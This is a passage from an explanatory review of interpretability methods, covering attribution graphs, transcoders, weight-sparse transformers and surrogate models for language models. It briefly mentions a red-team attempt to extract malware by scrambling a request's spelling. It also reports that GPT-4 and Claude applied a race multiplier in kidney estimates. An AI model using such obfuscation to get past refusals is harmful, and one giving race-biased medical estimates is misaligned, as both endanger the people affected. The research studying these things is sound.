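Before correction, the best replacement model for the 18-layer network predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, still cites the figure of about 50%.

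After correction, the replacement model matches the original exactly on the chosen prompt. The error terms would guarantee this even if every feature were meaningless, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. A more useful measure is the replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that the graph can trace back to the prompt's words instead of to error terms. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for separate transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports scores of about 0.8 on two small open models.

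A graph can have millions of arrows, so researchers also prune it. Pruning with the default settings removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" contains several parallel paths. In one, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for "6 + 9", which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the answer, using features for numbers around 30 and around 59 to activate one for sums near 92. Together, the paths produce 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. None of them uses the method taught in school, which is to carry the one.

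Ameisen and colleagues then intervened on Haiku itself, reversing the sign of one group of features at a time. Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the final-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The graph therefore correctly predicts that the final digit will be wrong and the answer will still be roughly the right size, but it doesn't reliably predict which digit will appear.

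Feature labels are another source of error because people choose them by looking at examples. Ameisen and colleagues first mislabeled a "6 + 9" feature as "sum ends in 5". They noticed the mistake only because they could plot the feature's activity for every pair of two-digit numbers. No such complete plot exists for a feature about harmful requests, for example.

They also removed features from the original model and measured the effects on later features. The sizes of these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. When they made the same change in the corrected replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over further layers. Short steps in a graph are therefore more reliable than long chains.

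In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* made the method available for open models. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, several groups have since reproduced many of the original findings.

### What the graphs leave out

The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. For example, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer to a feature that was active on the correct option, but it doesn't show how Haiku identified that option as correct, because that happened in the attention layers.

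Error terms can also dominate a graph. In one test, someone tried to get malware from the model by scrambling the request's spelling and capitalization. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what led the model to refuse. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this.

As with older surrogates, how closely a replacement matches the original model depends heavily on the test inputs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a network with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next word as the original 98.7% of the time, but this was on prompts from the narrow task under study. In *DifFRACT* (2026), researchers replaced all 32 MLPs they had targeted in an image generator, without error terms. The new images kept the overall composition and style but differed in textures, small objects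 and sharp edges. Such a replacement would therefore be little help in explaining faults in fine detail, such as badly drawn hands.

### Skipping a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows how a transcoder can match a network perfectly and still misdescribe it. The researchers built a tiny network by hand to check whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$, where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. Its first layer has four units:

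$$e=\max(0,a-b-1),\quad f=\max(0,b-a-1)$$
$$g=\max(0,c-d-1),\quad h=\max(0,d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same goes for $c$, $d$, $g$ and $h$. The second layer combines the results:

$$i=\max(0,e+f+g+h-1)$$

This is 1 only when both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Instead, four first-layer features were each active for one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer. Someone reading the transcoder would conclude that the network had memorised the answers, when it actually computes them in two steps. Cutting the connection between the layers breaks the original network, but the transcoder has no such connection.

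The training penalty favors letting early features write the final result over representing the step in between. The penalty for each active feature is proportional to the combined length of everything the feature writes. If a feature writes with strength 1 to one layer, that length is 1. Writing to a second layer with the same strength raises it to $\sqrt2$, or about 1.4, while using a separate feature for the second layer would bring the total to 2.

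The evidence from real language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true circuits. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. In graphs for Gemma 2, a small Google model, features from the first two layers accounted for nearly all the contributions to the output. Separate transcoders for each layer showed neither pattern. Some of the difference could be harmless, since cross-layer transcoders are supposed to merge repeated steps, such as those in the Copenhagen chain, but it is hard to tell a repeated step from a real intermediate one.

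*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general point with another of Anthropic's examples, in which a "Texas" feature becomes active before the model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph primarily explains the replacement model, and two mechanisms that give the same outputs on every test count as equally faithful. Intervening helps because researchers change the transcoder's features but observe the effect in the original model's output.

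### Features that are single neurons

Transcoders became popular because researchers thought a language model's own neurons were too hard to interpret. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) questioned this belief. They examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many features each closely matched a single neuron in both input and output. In the models' later layers, these features made up around half of all feature activity.

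The other features varied more when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start, and they poorly reproduced how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. Bastani and colleagues' surrogate trees had also varied from one run to the next.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model from the original model's neurons, keeping only the most active ones and adding a trained linear correction. It matched the original's next-word probabilities more closely than a transcoder-based replacement did, but reconstructed the MLPs' outputs less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct therefore seems to have no effect on the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons worse than transcoders on both measures, but they had not added a correction.

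Transcoders still have an advantage for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features and neurons that respond to particular two-word phrases, and checked the text that activated each one most strongly. That text matched the phrase 75.6% of the time for the transcoder's features, but almost never for the best neurons.

### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach, closer to Rudin's advice to avoid opaque models, is to train the language model itself to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a network's weights to be zero, so that each unit has few connections for a person to follow. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

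They trained the networks on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the circuit, the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with every other part fixed at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has just 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit in an early layer detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark.

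Gao and colleagues used a circuit for closing lists to predict that the network would make mistakes on long lists, which they hadn't yet tried. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, the network averages a signal from every opening bracket over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 symbols, but only 0.02 among 100. The network did make mistakes on long lists, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

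Sparse networks are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think such networks are unlikely ever to match the best models, so they tried using one as a surrogate, training it alongside an ordinary network with "bridges" between the two. At each layer, a bridge translates the ordinary network's activations into the sparse network's, and vice versa. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards outputs that stay close to the ordinary network's when a calculation starts in one network and crosses into the other partway through.

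The researchers tested the bridges by changing a unit in the sparse network and translating the change to the ordinary network. In one test, the text opened with a double quotation mark, and they altered the unit that represents the type of mark so that it indicated a single one. The ordinary network then became much more likely to close with a single mark. In the other test, they altered a unit that detects whether a line of code should end in a colon. This also shifted the ordinary network's prediction in the expected direction, but less strongly.

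The tests cover only two hand-picked units in four-layer networks, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. The tests show that these units correspond to something the ordinary network uses, but they don't show this for the rest of the circuit. To limit the computation needed for large models, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse network only on a narrow range of important cases, such as deception.

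### Circuits for a task the network never learned

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports an independent replication. Sparse networks again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked readable. But the search for the smallest circuit could find one that the full network doesn't use.

The clearest test used a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to produce "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The network had no reason to have learned this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The search had in effect built a new model by choosing which parts of the old one to remove. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts.

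Another test used sentences with two names, where the network had to choose the pronoun for the first. In all the examples used to find the circuits, one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. When both names had the same gender, the full network was right 81% of the time, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Many of the circuits were almost always wrong on these sentences, so they had used the second name. The original examples couldn't separate the two methods, just as the lender's records couldn't separate income from postcode.

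These tests set removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had used averages. The replication suggests that averages might have produced more faithful, though larger, circuits. It also stresses that the fault is in the search and doesn't show that training sparse networks is a bad idea. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) tests whether people can understand individual weights across everything the network was trained on, rather than on a chosen task.

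### Building a surrogate from a model's intermediate states

In *Latent Debate*, Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) built a different kind of surrogate for models that judge statements true or false. They took the model's activations at each layer for the last few words of the prompt and worked out how far each set leaned towards "true" or "false". They treated these leanings as arguments that support or attack one another, and combined them with a fixed formula to judge the statement true or false.

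The surrogate's verdict matched the original model's up to 97% of the time. But the surrogate starts from the original's activations, so the original still does most of the computation. The surrogate shows when layers support different verdicts, which Chen and colleagues found was a useful warning of a false answer. It doesn't show why a layer supports one verdict over the other.

### Can an open model explain a closed one?

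All these methods need access to a model's internals, which companies seldom give outsiders. An outsider can instead study an open model, which is no simpler than the closed one but easier to inspect, and hope that the findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity*, a Meta study by Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), measured how well this works for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

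Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage containing the answer. They measured a model's leaning towards yes as

$$\ell(x)=\log P(\text{yes})-\log P(\text{no})$$

and the importance of sentence $i$ as the change when they deleted it:

$$\Delta\ell_i=\ell(x)-\ell(x\text{ without sentence } i)$$

Both need only the probabilities that some companies publish with their models' answers. The table shows the median $r^2$ for each group of model pairs. $r^2$ is the squared correlation between two models' values, and it is 1 if one model's values can be turned into the other's by rescaling and shifting them.

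| Pairs of models | Agreement on answers | Agreement on which sentences matter |
|---|---|---|
| Both open | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| One open, one closed | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| All eleven models | 0.72 | 0.45 |

In every pair, the models agreed more on the answers than on the sentences that led to them. Even the closest pair, two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, scored 0.96 for answers and 0.83 for sentences.

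However, the scores in the first column are partly inflated. Two models that usually answer correctly will both lean towards yes on one group of questions and towards no on the other, so their answers will correlate strongly even if their confidence within each group is unrelated. For a small Llama model and GPT-4o, agreement on answers was 0.66 overall, but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups. Among questions that both models got right, agreement on sentences was higher than agreement on answers. This makes the difference between the columns less striking, but a typical score of 0.40 for sentences still means that an open model is a poor guide to which sentences a closed one relies on.

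The attention an open model paid to a sentence had almost no relationship with how much deleting that sentence affected a closed model (a median of about 0.001). A researcher might expect otherwise, because attention patterns were very similar across the open models, with a median score of 0.90. Deleting sentences was more informative than examining attention, even though it needs no access to a model's internals. Chlenski and colleagues call this an "access-validity inversion".

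They couldn't include Claude or GPT-5 models, which don't provide the necessary probabilities. An auditor who studies one of these closed models by tracing circuits in an open model would rely on two stand-ins: a transcoder for the open model, and the open model for the closed one.

### Linear surrogates for medical predictions

Other researchers have fitted older kinds of surrogate to closed language models. For *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026), Han, Kim and colleagues invented 20,000 patients with 20 risk factors for heart disease and described each patient in words to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked each model ten times for the patient's ten-year risk, then fitted a linear model to the answers.

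Some of the coefficients differed oddly between the language models. A larger waist relative to the hips is an established risk factor, but its coefficient was about nine times larger for Claude than for GPT-4, and for Gemini it was slightly negative, though not significantly.

Their other main experiment was about kidney function. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. An older formula also multiplied the result by about 1.16 for Black patients, an adjustment that medical societies have since rejected. Han, Kim and colleagues gave the language models these facts along with the patient's race, and fitted a formula of the same form to the models' estimates. The multiplier for Black patients was 1.15 for GPT-4, 1.23 for Claude and 1.01 for Gemini. GPT-4 and Claude therefore estimated considerably better kidney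 function for Black patients than for otherwise identical white patients.

This is much stronger evidence of a race effect than ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS scores, where other differences between defendants might explain the result. Here the researchers chose each patient's race independently of the other facts, and the language models received no other information. The multiplier could still vary, for example between younger and older patients, but the average effect is probably due to race alone. Anyone with access to the same model can check the effect by changing one word in a prompt.

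The heart-disease surrogates performed well on real patients, but this doesn't establish their fidelity to GPT-4. Han, Kim and colleagues tested them on 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a long-running health study. They measured how often a model gave the higher risk to whichever of two people had a heart attack or similar event first. The GPT-4 surrogate scored 0.736, compared with 0.726 for a formula that American guidelines recommend. In the kidney experiment, the surrogates' answers clearly differed from those of the language models, which clustered around particular values while the surrogates' were spread smoothly.

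The researchers also used SHAP on the heart-disease surrogate to explain individual predictions. As with Microsoft's dashboard, the SHAP scores explain the surrogate's predictions, not the original model's.

### Dead salmons

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for explaining AI models produce convincing explanations even of networks that have learned nothing. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photos of people. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested so many points in the brain that some were bound to look significant by chance.

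The paper's demonstration ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights. A probe trained on the activations could tell positive from negative reviews better than chance. Even random weights preserve some information about which words a sentence contains, which helps explain the result. But someone who had run the probe only on a trained network might have concluded that the network had learned to recognise sentiment. The paper also cites evidence that sparse autoencoders find readable features in random networks.

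Its remedy begins by treating every explanation as a surrogate model, including those from methods designed to explain. Whoever produces one has to specify three things: the questions $q$ it should answer about the network and how often each comes up, the set $\mathcal{E}$ of allowed explanations, and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. The best explanation is then the one with the smallest average error:

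$$\hat e=\underset{e\in\mathcal{E}}{\arg\min}\;\mathbb{E}_q\big[D\big(q(\text{network}),\,q(e)\big)\big]$$

For TREPAN, the only question is what the network outputs for a given input, the allowed explanations are small trees, and the error is how often the tree and the network disagree. An attribution graph is also used to predict the effects of interventions, for example what happens if a feature is suppressed. It can therefore fail in ways that a tree can't, so it is a more informative explanation if it passes these extra tests.

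Researchers have often not scored purpose-built methods this way. A saliency map or a list of features doesn't predict anything until someone specifies which questions it should answer. The paper recommends that researchers state those questions, report the remaining error and the uncertainty of the result, and compare the result with the same analysis of a suitable random network. For example, if a probe is 75% accurate on a trained network and 70% accurate on a random one, and guessing would give 50%, only five of the 25 percentage points above chance can be credited to training.

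The nonsense task for sparse circuits was a test of this kind, since the search found a mechanism even though none existed. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured another part of the uncertainty by retraining a transcoder from a new random start.

The paper describes the comparison with random networks as a low bar, because two incompatible explanations can both pass it. Some networks compute an answer by several routes, each sufficient on its own. If a network has two, one researcher may find the first, show that it can produce the answer alone, and report it as the mechanism, while another does the same with the second. Removing just one route doesn't change the answer, because the other compensates. A researcher has to remove both at once to discover that there are two, and may not think to try after finding one satisfying explanation.
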